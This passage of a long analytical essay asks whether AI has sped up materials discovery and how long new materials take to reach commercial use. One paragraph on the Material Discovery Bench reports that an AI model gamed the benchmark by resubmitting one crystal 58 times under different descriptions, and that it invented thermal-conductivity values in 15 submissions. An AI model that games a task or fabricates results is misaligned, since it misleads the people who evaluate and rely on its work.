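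In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, a more recent reply, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute that ideas are the problem. They followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that the average number per unit of research input had risen, but that the firms' growth, after allowing for growth in their patents, had declined. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, patents per research dollar have risen 50% since 1977. "Breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, have tripled per dollar.

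Asterisk concludes that companies invent as well as ever but that markets have become worse at rewarding the best firms. This may explain part of the economy-wide slowdown, but it is a less convincing explanation for transistors, because chipmakers brought denser chips to market on schedule and still needed 18 times the effort. Patents are also an uncertain measure of ideas, since companies can change how readily they file them. The average patent's stock-market value has fallen, which could mean that markets reward good inventions less or that the inventions are worth less.

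*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that ideas may also be getting harder to find while people get better at finding them. The growth rate depends on which effect is stronger. The post notes that growth has accelerated over most of history, so diminishing returns need not dominate. In the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, though, the gains have come mostly from doing more research, not from research becoming more productive. Clancy finds few exceptions across a wide range of other measures.

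### What would count as a break?

For batteries, a break in the trend would mean about a decade of much faster growth in energy per kilogram, in cells that people can buy. A good cell now stores about 275 watt-hours per kilogram. Growth of 4% a year would take that to about 410 by 2036, and growth of 8% to about 590. A cell that stored 600 by then would be strong evidence of acceleration. It would also have to last as long and cost about as much as its rivals, because laboratories can often raise one property by sacrificing another.

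To show that materials discovery had sped up, several unrelated materials would have to improve unusually fast in the same period. A single new superconducting record would not be enough, even a large one, because that record has always risen in jumps. This applies even to a room-temperature superconductor, which would transform the field. The lack of a speed-up in silicon cells and neodymium magnets is not evidence against faster discovery, because their limits would prevent them from improving faster however productive researchers were.

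The number of known compounds could also break from its trend without much practical effect. AI can add predicted compounds far faster than 4.4% a year, but Llanos and colleagues counted substances reported in the scientific literature. A fair comparison would include only predicted compounds that someone has synthesized.

The most demanding test is whether research productivity stops falling. If it falls as fast in a field as it has across the US economy, the field has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace. A field that kept up its growth for 13 years on a research budget that stayed flat relative to researchers' wages would therefore have become much more productive at research than the US trend predicts. The budget has to include spending on computers and robots. Otherwise, a laboratory that replaced half its chemists with equally expensive machines,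 with no change in output, would appear to have doubled its productivity.

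## Has AI sped up the discovery of materials?

AI has greatly reduced the computing needed to predict new compounds and simulate how they behave, and robots have sped up some laboratory work. It is much less clear whether useful new materials are arriving any faster. Nobody has made most of the predicted compounds, and chemists who try often get a known compound or a mixture instead.

Three projects show how sharply the number of candidate materials falls between computer prediction and the laboratory. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts stable crystals. *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ElementsClaw, a system built to look for superconductors. *Material Discovery Bench* (Discovered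 Materials, August 2026) tests whether general-purpose AI models can find new insulating materials for computer chips.

| Project | Starting candidates | Selected by computer | Made in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME | Over 1 billion | 381,000 | 736, all by other groups |
| ElementsClaw | 2.4 million | 68,000 | 4 |
| Material Discovery Bench | Open-ended search | Over 500 | 1 attempt under way |

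These numbers don't give a success rate, because chemists have not tried to make most of the candidates. Other researchers made the compounds that match the 736 GNoME crystals without GNoME's help, so the matches are evidence that its predictions can be right, but not that it led anyone to a new compound.

### How GNoME predicts crystals

A compound's stability depends on the energies of the other materials its atoms could form. For example, a compound AB will tend to break down if the same atoms have a lower energy as a mixture of A₂B and B. Researchers therefore find the lowest known energy at each composition and join these points into a boundary called the convex hull. A compound on the hull has no lower-energy mixture to turn into among the compounds considered so far.

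GNoME looks for such compounds in a loop:

1. Software proposes candidates, for example by swapping elements in known crystals.
2. A neural network estimates each candidate's energy and discards those that look unstable.
3. Density functional theory (DFT) computes the energies of the rest.
4. The results join the training data, so the network makes better estimates in the next round.

The share of candidates reaching DFT that turned out to be stable rose from under 6% at the start to over 80% after six rounds. The number of DFT calculations needed to find one stable crystal therefore fell from at least about 17 to little more than one. This is a large acceleration, but only in predicting which crystals are stable.

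The project's best-known figure is 2.2 million new crystals. All of them were stable compared with the crystals in older databases, but many were unstable compared with other new crystals. Once Merchant and colleagues had added them all to the hull, only 381,000 were still on it, less than a fifth of the total. Future searches will probably remove more, just as GNoME displaced at least 5,000 crystals that earlier databases had listed as stable.

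The predictions did well in two checks. When Merchant and colleagues recalculated the two- and three-element compounds with a more accurate form of DFT, 84% remained stable. GNoME had also predicted 2,202 of the 3,182 compositions added to the Materials Project, a large public database, after the team copied it in 2021.

### Are the predicted crystals new?

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024), the experienced materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri looked through GNoME's list and found nothing strikingly new, although they expected a list of almost 385,000 entries to contain something that was. More than 41,000 entries, about 11%, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and promethium, which would rule out most practical uses.

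They also picked ten entries at random and found the underlying structure of all ten in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, which records crystals studied experimentally. Ten is a small sample, but if only 70% of the entries had a known structure, the chance of finding all ten would be less than 3%.

The most common problem was that the predicted crystals were too ordered. DFT assigns each position in a crystal to one element, but in real crystals similar elements often share the same positions at random. For example, GNoME lists compounds in which terbium and samarium occupy separate positions, although the two are so alike that they would almost certainly mix. These compounds look new but are probably blends of known crystals.

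Heat favours the blend. Mixing equal numbers of two elements at random lowers the free energy, which determines what is stable at a given temperature, by

kT ln 2

for each shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this comes to about 76 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV). Suppose the ordered crystal has an advantage of 30 meV per position at absolute zero, the temperature that the databases assume. The random mixture would overtake it at about 230 °C, well below the temperatures at which chemists usually make such compounds.

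The crystals' low symmetry suggests that false order affects much of the list, because giving similar atoms separate positions makes a crystal less symmetrical. About a third of GNoME's entries belong to four symmetry classes, none of which has a centre of symmetry. Only one such class is among the 24 most common in known crystals, and it accounts for about 1% of structures.

Cheetham and Seshadri still think the underlying approach is sound, because most of the overall compositions are believable. They recommend building in more chemical knowledge and checking candidates against known crystals before calling them new. They also object to the word "materials", which they would use only for compounds that have shown some useful property.

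### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab was supposed to close the gap between predicting materials and making them. The original paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

Language models trained on published recipes choose the ingredients and temperatures. Robots mix and heat the powders, then shine X-rays at the product. Each crystal structure scatters X-rays at characteristic angles, so software can compare the measured pattern with the one expected for the target. If the target makes up less than half of the sample, the software tries another recipe.

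Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the X-ray patterns and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They found at least one problem in 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes:

- In 24 cases, there was no evidence for the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known.
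- In 18 cases, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one very poorly.
- In 8 cases, the team had compared the product with a different structure from the one predicted.
- In 3 cases, the compound had been identified correctly but was already in the crystal database.

Five of the products were lead–antimony oxides whose disordered forms chemists had reported in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, so they don't consider their own fits definitive. But anyone who claims a new material has to show that it is new, and a known compound explained most of the diffraction patterns at least as well as the proposed new one.

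In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team responded with *Author Correction*, stating that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They re-examined the patterns by hand and upheld the platform's conclusion for 36 of the 40 reported successes; the other four were inconclusive. The corrected paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, drops the word "novel" from its title and reports 36 compounds from 57 targets.

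The remaining disagreement is partly about definitions, because the corrected count includes partly disordered versions of a target. By that looser standard, the A-Lab succeeded about twice a day. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that the record supports the claim of automated synthesis, but that the correction limits the claims of novelty. The review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* still credits the A-Lab with the original figure of 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

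### How often does a predicted compound form?

Like the A-Lab, a stricter test at the University of Florida took its targets from databases of predicted compounds. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) chose 34 predicted three-element compounds, melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, and examined what formed. They counted a compound as new only if it had an ordered structure and nobody had reported it before.

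Three compounds met this standard: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Another five targets formed ordered compounds that were already known in some form, though nobody had worked out the structure of one of them, YCoSi₃. Ten gave a disordered relative of the predicted compound, though X-rays could not rule out the predicted order in three of them. Eleven separated into several other substances, and the last five gave a different solid mixture or something the team could not identify.

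Di Gianluca and colleagues compare their result with earlier tests, and the table uses their account of each. The tests define "made" differently.

| Test | Attempted | Made | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 at most |
| A-Lab, as corrected | 57 | 36 | 0, according to Leeman and colleagues |
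| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

Gautier's team did by far the best. They worked within one family of compounds that chemists understand well and calculated the competing compounds themselves instead of relying on a database. Their six purest products were at least 130 meV per atom more stable than the alternatives, about five times the typical margin for the compounds that formed in Florida. Careful prediction can work very well, but success in one favourable family is weak evidence about a list of 381,000 compounds.

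AI may also help chemists choose better targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues found that 11 of their 34 targets passed three tests: the compound was below the hull in one major database, one AI model gave it less than a 20% chance of being disordered, and another predicted that its atoms would stay in place when slightly disturbed. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. This pattern was found in the same 34 results, so the tests will probably do less well on new targets. But even if only half of the targets that passed were to form, that would be about double the rate of 8 in 34 they got without the tests.

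The databases need improvement, because their predictions of which materials are stable often conflict. Of the 31 targets listed in more than one database, 14 were below the convex hull in one and above it in another.

### Thousands of candidates, few recipes

ElementsClaw shows how little computing it now takes to screen materials. It screened 2.4 million crystals in the equivalent of 28 hours on a single graphics chip, or about 24 crystals a second. It combines a model trained on 125 million atomic structures with a language model that searches the literature, and people guide it throughout. It produced 68,000 candidate superconductors, compared with about 2,000 ordered crystals in SuperCon, a superconductor database compiled over decades.

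Li and colleagues then made four new superconductors. The best superconducts only below 6.5 K, and the others below 5.9 K, 3.5 K and 2.5 K. The record at normal pressure is 151 K. All four combine rhenium with zirconium or hafnium, so they are closely related. They show that the system can find real superconductors, but without the number of failed attempts, we can infer little about the other 68,000 candidates.

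Material Discovery Bench tested AI models on a more practical problem. Chipmakers want to stack memory directly on processors, but the heat gets trapped, partly because the insulating layers conduct it badly. Discovered Materials asked seven AI models to find insulators that conduct heat well, are strong enough and have suitable electrical properties. The models found more than 500 previously unknown candidates that passed the computational tests.

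The models also had to propose a way to make each material as a thin film. Only one recipe, from GPT-5.6 Sol, was plausible enough to attempt, and some would have been dangerous to try. The grader judged 81% of GPT-5.6 Sol's recipes critically flawed, along with 88% of Claude Fable 5's, 96% of Claude Opus 5's and all of Kimi K3's.

The grader was itself a language model. Specialists in thin films wrote its marking criteria and checked its judgements against their own, which makes the scores more credible. But it may have rejected recipes that would have worked, and the one it accepted could still fail. Newer versions of some of the models have since come out and may do better.

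Some models gamed the task. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same crystal 58 times by describing it with ever larger repeating blocks, much as one could describe a wallpaper by two repeats of its pattern instead of one. In another, it made up the thermal conductivity in 15 consecutive submissions. The company noticed both problems, but these cases show why a count of computed materials is worth little without good checks for duplicates and false data.

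Discovered Materials, which develops chip materials with large semiconductor companies, has a commercial interest in the results. The benchmark shows models finding hundreds of candidates but failing to make them, which is good publicity for a company with its own laboratory. The result is still plausible, because it matches what happened when chemists elsewhere tried to make predicted compounds.

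In November 2026 the company offered $1 million in prizes for solving five open problems in materials science. Fernholz's *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* reports that it had first let leading AI models work on them for several days each, with internet access, and that the models made little headway. The company's co-founder, Advaith Sridhar, says problems in this field are harder to specify than those in mathematics, where an answer is clearly right or wrong. This is probably part of why models have advanced less here, but a few days of work on five problems is a small test, and more computing power or a newer model might solve some of them.

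### Learned force fields

AI has had a clearer success in simulating how atoms move. titotal describes a panel on AI in the field where three leading professors all named learned force fields as promising. One of them said that little else in machine learning was yet concrete.

A force field is a formula that gives the forces on atoms from their positions. Software uses these forces to move every atom by a tiny step, recalculates them, and repeats this millions of times. DFT can also supply the forces, but it has to calculate the distribution of the electrons at every step. The computation DFT needs typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so a simulation with ten times as many atoms takes about 1,000 times as much computation. With a force field, the computation usually grows in proportion to the number of atoms, so the same simulation takes only about ten times as much.

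Experts used to have to build a force field by hand for each kind of substance, and the result was often inaccurate. Now a neural network can learn the forces from a set of DFT calculations and reproduce them with a small fraction of the computation. According to a review that titotal quotes, studies that once needed a supercomputer can now run on a laptop.

Some force fields also work for substances they were not trained on. Merchant and colleagues trained one on GNoME's calculations and used it to predict how well lithium and other ions move through solids, which matters for safer batteries. DFT simulations of this process usually cover only a few hundred atoms for less than a billionth of a second. The team tested the force field on 623 compositions absent from its training data, and its predictions improved steadily with more training data. For one compound, it outperformed a specialized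 model trained on hundreds of examples of that compound.

Learned force fields speed up both the search for materials and the study of known ones. In the Florida test, one such model predicted that eight of the 34 targets had no stable structure below the hull, and none of the eight formed. But a force field normally inherits the errors of the calculations it learned from. It also can't always predict which structure will form. For the compound YCoSi, the model predicted that two structures were stable, and only the experiment showed which one formed.

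### Self-driving laboratories

Self-driving laboratories work best when a machine can quickly measure success as a number. One system in the review of these laboratories makes and tests an estimated 216 thin-film devices per working day. It first made solar cells from plastic-like materials. Another system adjusted ten settings for making perovskite solar cells, a newer type, and reached efficiencies above 23%.

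The software that chooses the experiments matters as much as the robots. Ten settings with five possible values each give almost ten million combinations, and testing them all would take more than 120 years even at 216 a day. A program that learns from each result can concentrate on the promising combinations and may need only a few hundred tests.

Two trials in 2026 went further by letting language models choose the research question. Both concerned reactions for making drug-like molecules, so they are evidence about automated research in general, not about new materials. The company Molecule.one provided the robotic laboratory and its own AI system, Maria.

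The first trial used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which proposed adding a mild oxidant to a reaction that chemists often struggle with. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) announced the result in June. R&D World reports that the laboratory ran 10,080 reactions and that the average yield, the share of the possible product obtained, rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. The share of reactions with yields above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. When chemists repeated 14 of the reactions by hand, the additive raised the yield in 11 and more than doubled it in eight.

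People still wrote the prompts, approved and corrected the experiments, did the final checks and wrote the paper. The work took three months from first idea to finished paper, according to *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, sjastrzebski's account from inside Molecule.one.

The second trial used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and took one month. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that the system spent three days planning how to remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule and join two common building blocks. Almost all of the 384 experiments in the first round failed. Chemists found that two ingredients used in nearly all of them were incompatible, which neither they nor the AI had foreseen. After they replaced one of the two, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, and then six of seven in the final round. The AI also misread some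 of the papers it cited.

According to IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese report on the trial, Maria planned the 384 experiments in 30 minutes, but setting them up, running them and analysing the results took about eight days. A faster model would save little of that time, though it might have avoided the wasted round. The two projects had different goals, so the drop from three months to one doesn't show that automated chemistry became three times as fast.

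### Why materials are harder than proteins

AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of chemical units, and two of its creators won a Nobel Prize. Many people hope for a similar breakthrough in materials, but proteins had three advantages that materials lack. The sequence usually determines most of the shape, researchers had already measured a great many shapes in a standard format, and every cell makes proteins in much the same way.

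**Data.** The crystal database that Cheetham and Seshadri searched holds only about 200,000 entries, some of which describe the same compound. Most lack information on strength, lifetime, cost or failed recipes. Merchant and colleagues point out that computers can generate unlimited new training data for crystals. Such data help with questions that DFT can answer, but they don't teach a model how to make anything. Smit and Garcia conclude in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* (2026) that AI will produce real materials only when combined with deep chemical knowledge.

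About half of the entries in the crystal database are disordered, meaning that different elements share some positions. A model that handles only perfectly ordered crystals can misidentify a known material as new, as happened with MatterGen, Microsoft's system for designing materials. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025) describes how MatterGen proposed TaCr₂O₆ as a new compound, which chemists then made in a disordered form. Di Gianluca and colleagues note that this form had already been made in 1971.

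A protein is a single molecule, but the strength of a metal part depends on its atoms, the boundaries between its microscopic grains, and cracks that may be millimetres long. Such cracks are more than a million times larger than an atom, and no single kind of simulation covers the whole range.

Two pieces of steel with the same composition can behave very differently depending on how they were made. If a smith heats one until it glows and plunges it into water, it becomes hard and brittle, while slow cooling leaves it much softer. A useful model would therefore have to predict the effects of every production step, and often of the order of the steps. Even the same recipe can give different results in two laboratories if one furnace runs slightly hotter.

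The problem may still be solvable, but this evidence suggests that better experimental data will matter more than a longer list of predicted crystals. Some investors agree. Observer's *Jeff Bezos-Backed Startup Receives $300M Seed Round to Build an A.I. Scientist* (2025) reports on Periodic Labs, a company that plans to have AI learn from its own automated laboratories. One of its founders, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, worked on both GNoME and the A-Lab.

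### Which stages have sped up?

The number of useful new materials found each year is the product of three things:

attempts per year × share of attempts that give a new compound × share of new compounds that prove useful.

Prediction and simulation help only as far as they improve one of these three terms. Both have become much faster. Predicting a stable crystal now takes less than a tenth as many DFT calculations as it did in the late 2010s.

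Robots have increased the number of attempts in some areas, especially powders, thin films and small-scale chemistry. Their effect on the whole field is unknown because nobody publishes a count of all attempts.

Better predictions could raise the share of attempts that succeed. If the Florida tests work on new targets, a laboratory might make two or three times as many of the compounds it aims for from the same number of experiments. So far, though, the confirmed gains are tiny. Individual projects have added three or four compounds, too few to have a visible effect on a crystal database that gains about 12,000 entries a year.

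There is no good evidence yet that a larger share of new compounds prove useful. The Toner-Rodgers study, which MIT disavowed, had seemed to provide some by following an AI tool's effect through to product prototypes. No one has shown that the new compounds from Florida or ElementsClaw have a practical advantage over existing materials.

AI-found materials in commercial use would be the strongest evidence, but they may be hard to identify. Companies often keep their formulas secret, and AI may have helped develop a product without discovering its main ingredient. In November 2026, Discovered Materials was still looking for its first industrially useful material. Sridhar said in August that he hoped to have one within a year, and he now expects it sooner.

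## How much could AI shorten the path from a new material to its use?

A new material takes about ten years to reach its first commercial use, according to industry experts, and only about a quarter of that time goes into finding and designing it. Even if AI did this instantly, the whole process would be only about 1.3 times as fast. For larger gains, AI would also have to speed up production, testing and certification, or let companies do more of these steps at the same time.

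### What happens after discovery

Scaling up production from grams to tonnes can change a material. A large batch heats and cools more slowly than a small one, so it may end up with a different internal structure and properties. Engineers also have to check that the material lasts, and makers of aircraft parts and medical implants need it certified. If demand is high, someone has to build a factory and then raise its yield, the share of output good enough to sell.

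Ingredients can be a problem too. Companies that make nanomaterials need extremely pure chemicals, but their suppliers often focus on larger customers with lower purity standards, according to a 2018 report for NIST, the US measurement and standards agency. The companies therefore have to test each delivery themselves.

The material with the best properties is not always the best one to manufacture. Suppose one alloy is strongest with exactly 10% nickel but much weaker with 9% or 11%, while another is slightly weaker at its best but keeps nearly the same strength between 8% and 12%. A factory that can't control the nickel precisely should choose the second, but an AI system that searches only for the highest strength would choose the first.

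The lithium-ion battery took over twenty years to go from idea to mass use. Researchers proposed it in the mid-1970s, the first cells went on sale in 1991, and it became widely used in the late 1990s, mainly in portable electronics. In 2011 carmakers had still not fully adopted it, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011).

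### Three timelines

*Economic Analysis of National Needs for Technology Infrastructure* (Scott, Walsh and colleagues, 2018), the study behind the NIST report, has the best estimates of how long each stage takes. It draws on interviews with more than 120 industry experts. NIST has also published detailed histories of Ferrium M54, a steel for US Navy aircraft, and Gorilla Glass 3, a glass for phone screens.

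All three timelines use the same four stages. Design ends when researchers choose a composition. Development covers laboratory samples and pilot production. Manufacturing covers full-scale trials and standard-setting, and deployment ends with the first commercial use.

| Stage | Experts' average | Ferrium M54 | Gorilla Glass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 31 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| Development | 36 months | 28 months | 7 months |
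| Manufacturing | 24 months | 54 months | 3 months |
| Deployment | 30 months | 16 months | 7 months |
| Total | About 10 years | 9 years | 22 months |
| Speed-up if design took no time | 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |

NIST's *QuesTek's Ferrium® M54® Steel for Hook Shank Application* shows how the time was spent. The company QuesTek designed the steel in 2007 using computer models and its own databases. The Navy eventually used it for the arm of the tailhook that stops a plane landing on an aircraft carrier. In rig tests, the new part lasted more than twice as long as the old one.

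Most of the delays had little to do with the choice of alloy. QuesTek had no large furnace, so its test batch had to wait for a gap in another company's production schedule. Finding money for the next phase took time. Official strength values for aircraft design required ten production lots. Machinists had practised on a softer version of the steel and had trouble with the hardened, thin-walled parts.

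Corning avoided most of these problems with Gorilla Glass 3. It already had models, production-scale melting tanks and experience from two earlier versions. Phone glass also needs no certification, which NIST notes often takes a year or more in other industries. But Gorilla Glass 3 improved on an existing product, and both cases are success stories about computer modelling, so neither is typical.

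### The bottleneck arithmetic

The last row of the table follows from Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to explain why adding processors speeds up a program less than one might expect. If a stage takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

In the experts' estimates, design takes 2.6 of 10.2 years, so f is about 0.25. Making design ten times faster speeds up the whole process 1.30 times. Making it a hundred times faster speeds up the process 1.34 times, about as much as instant design would. *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Darío Gil, the US energy official who leads the Genesis Mission, predicted that research would become a hundred times faster. If that applied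 only to design, a new material would still take more than seven years to reach use.

If design and development took no time, the process would be 2.2 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, all four stages together would have to take about one year.

The growth of computing offers a rough test of this arithmetic. According to slides from the World Materials Forum, computing capacity doubled about every 14 months from 1986 to 2015. If experiments had sped up at the same rate, one that took a year in 1986 would have taken a second in 2015. Materials researchers benefited greatly from this growth, but estimates of the time from laboratory to market are still in years or decades.

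Design is also a fairly small part of the cost. The table combines the experts' estimates of how many projects enter each stage for every material that reaches use, how long each stage lasts, and what it costs per year.

| Stage | Projects per material in use | Yearly cost per project (design = 1) | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 9.8 | 1 | 19% |
| Development | 2.9 | 3.9 | 25% |
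| Manufacturing | 1.4 | 16.5 | 34% |
| Deployment | 1.0 | 11.9 | 22% |

Making design free would therefore save only about a fifth of the money, even though about ten projects start for each one that succeeds. All these numbers are averages of expert opinion, and only about 50 of the experts estimated how long deployment takes.

### Did the Materials Genome Initiative halve the time?

In 2011, well before the current wave of AI, the US government launched the Materials Genome Initiative to speed up this process by promoting shared data, computer models and closer cooperation between theorists and experimenters. The National Science and Technology Council said new materials usually took 10 to 20 years to go from first research to first use, and aimed to cut that time by more than half. It also quoted an earlier forecast that better computer tools could cut it to two or three years.

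Nobody knows whether the programme has met its goal, partly because the time materials took to reach the market before it began had not been properly measured. Five years after the launch, NIST's *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016) reported that there was still no consistent method for measuring time to market across materials and industries.

Later reviews don't establish whether development has become faster. The National Academies' *NSF Efforts to Achieve the Nation's Vision for the Materials Genome Initiative* (2023) again gave the usual development time as 10 to 20 years or more, after government agencies had invested over $1 billion, and treated halving it as a future goal. But its example was the same lithium-ion battery that the 2011 document used, so the unchanged figure is not a new measurement. In 2025 the engineering magazine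 *The Bridge* put the traditional process at 15 to 20 years or more.

Some projects have gone faster. NIST reports that General Electric developed new jet-engine alloys in nine years instead of the usual 15, and that the metals in Apple watches took about two years. QuesTek's *Harnessing the Power of AI in Materials Digital Transformation* claims that leading companies now go from design to deployment in under two years. QuesTek sells this kind of design work. Its own M54 steel took nine years, although that project started in 2007.

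Friedersdorf and Warren (2025), two government officials involved in the initiative, report in *Accelerating Materials Innovation* that the approach has had its greatest successes where theory and software are mature, as in metals, and where the new material is close to a known one. Polymers are harder to model. Even for metals, engineers often lack the experimental data they need, and collecting it remains the main bottleneck.

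The experts interviewed in 2018 estimated that much better data, models and pilot facilities would cut the time to bring a new material into use from 10.2 years to 6.6, a reduction of 35%. They expected the cost of each material that reached use to fall much further, by about 65%. The same budget could then pay for almost three times as many materials, although each would still take more than six years.

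### How AI could do better

Those estimates may be too low for today's AI, because Scott and colleagues asked about better infrastructure, not AI systems that could do much of an engineer's work. More capable AI could save time in several ways.

Robots could shorten development by running experiments in parallel. Suppose a company needs six rounds of trials, each lasting six months, to find a good production process. If robots let it test ten recipes at once instead of one, it might finish in two rounds and save two years. Robots can also work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a person on a normal schedule. But more robots help less when each experiment depends on the result of the last one.

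The main benefit of simulation is usually that it lets companies avoid starting expensive tests that a material would fail. The NIST report calls it a common misconception that simulation saves time mainly by reducing the number of tests a material must pass. Simulation can also justify starting the next step early. QuesTek used data from three production batches to predict strength values that officially required data from ten lots. The prediction gave the Navy enough confidence to pay for the first three parts before the steel had final approval.

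If AI could pick only the projects that would succeed, companies would no longer have to start ten to get one material into use. Based on the cost figures above, the same budget would then deliver about 75% more materials. Output would not double, because successful projects are expensive too.

Better predictions could save more time by letting companies overlap stages, building factories before testing ends. A project that enters development now has about a 35% chance of reaching use, so a company that built a factory for every project would waste almost two for each one it used. If AI raised the chance to 90%, the company would waste only one for every nine it used. Amdahl's law doesn't limit this kind of gain, because the law assumes the stages happen one after another.

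**Robot builders.** Robots that could build laboratories and factories would shorten the wait for equipment and might make it much cheaper. This is probably the most speculative of the five, because robots still do little unsupervised work in unfamiliar places.

### Physics, money and rules

How far these methods can go depends on what causes each delay.

| Delay | Main cause | What might shorten it |
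|---|---|---|
| Ageing and wear tests | Physics | Harsher tests, predictions from early wear |
| Crystal growth and curing | Physics | A different process |
| Certification | Rules | Wider acceptance of simulations |
| Waiting for a furnace or pilot plant | Money | Spare equipment |
| Waiting for the next grant or contract | Money and rules | Faster funding decisions |
| Scarce or impure ingredients | Money | Earlier and larger orders |
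| Building a factory | Money, then physics | Existing plants, robot builders |
| Raising the yield | Physics | Better sensors and process models |

Ageing is the hardest delay to remove. Testing 100 samples for a month doesn't show what happens to one sample after 100 months. Engineers often speed up ageing with heat, using the rule of thumb that chemical reactions double in speed with every 10 °C rise. By that rule, a coating tested at 40 °C above its normal temperature would age 16 times as fast, and ten years of ageing would take seven and a half months. But the extra heat may set off a reaction that would never happen in normal use, making the result misleading.

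AI might learn to predict a material's lifetime from its first weeks of wear. But training and checking such a model requires data from similar materials that were observed until they failed, so it should work better for variations on familiar materials than for completely new ones.

Curing times are often easier to work around. Engineers usually judge concrete by its strength after 28 days, and a faster computer can't shorten that time. But a laboratory can pour hundreds of mixes on the same day, so it waits four weeks per round of experiments, not per mix.

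Certification is a rule, but it often exists because materials can fail in dangerous ways. A broken aircraft tailhook, unlike a cracked phone screen, can kill someone. Regulators could accept more simulations as evidence if they had a good record of predicting test results, but building that record would take years.

Gorilla Glass 3 suggests that physical limits allow some materials to reach use in under two years. The steel took almost five times as long, and many of its documented delays involved funding, scheduling and qualification. Enough money and better rules could probably save years for many materials, with or without AI. The minimum time is likely to be longer for a part that must last for decades.

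### A century of progress in a decade?

Some forecasts are far more ambitious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He accepts that experiments on cells and animals take time, but expects AI to find ways around many such limits. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years.

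These forecasts are about how much progress happens in a period, whereas Amdahl's law limits how quickly a single project can finish. Ten times as many projects could deliver ten times as many materials a year even if each project still took ten years, but the increase would be delayed. If the number of projects rose tenfold in 2027 and each took 6.6 years, the extra materials would start to reach use in 2033 or 2034.

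The delay matters more when each advance depends on the one before. Suppose engineers need experience with one generation of a material in real products before they can design the next. If each generation takes about ten years, a century contains ten. Fitting those ten into a decade would require each to take a year, however many projects ran in parallel. A century of progress in a decade is therefore more plausible for many separate improvements than for a long chain of dependent ones. Materials research includes both, and nobody has measured the proportions.

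### The Genesis Mission's goal

The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission has the more modest target of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (McKenzie 2025). According to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026), Gil applies this goal to all American research and development, which costs about $1 trillion a year.

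The government has not said how it will measure this. The executive order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), contains no doubling target. It requires a yearly report on matters such as the number of users, scientific advances, publications, prototypes and commercial products, but not on output per dollar or per researcher. At an event in Chicago, Gil and two laboratory directors avoided tying success to any single outcome, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

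Some parts of the mission do have clear targets. POWER's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges* reports that the targets include halving the time needed to deploy nuclear power and cutting its operating costs by more than half. These two are easier to check because people already record construction times and costs.

How hard it is to double research productivity depends heavily on how it is measured. Papers per dollar might double simply because AI makes papers easier to write. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) says that research now needs more people to achieve the same results, which suggests a measure like the one Bloom and colleagues use. They found that research productivity in the US economy fell by 5.3% a year. If that continued, productivity would drop by about 40% in a decade, so doubling today's level would mean reaching 3.4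 times the level expected from the trend.

A good measure of progress in materials would be the number that reach commercial use per dollar of research, adjusted for researchers' wages. But that number will respond slowly, because at the experts' average pace, a material whose design began when the mission launched in November 2025 would reach use in early 2036, just after the ten-year deadline. The government could measure progress sooner by recording how long each stage takes and how many projects complete it. In the 2018 estimates, for example, 48% of projects that entered development went on to manufacturing.

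## Can an intelligence explosion happen while materials science stays slow?

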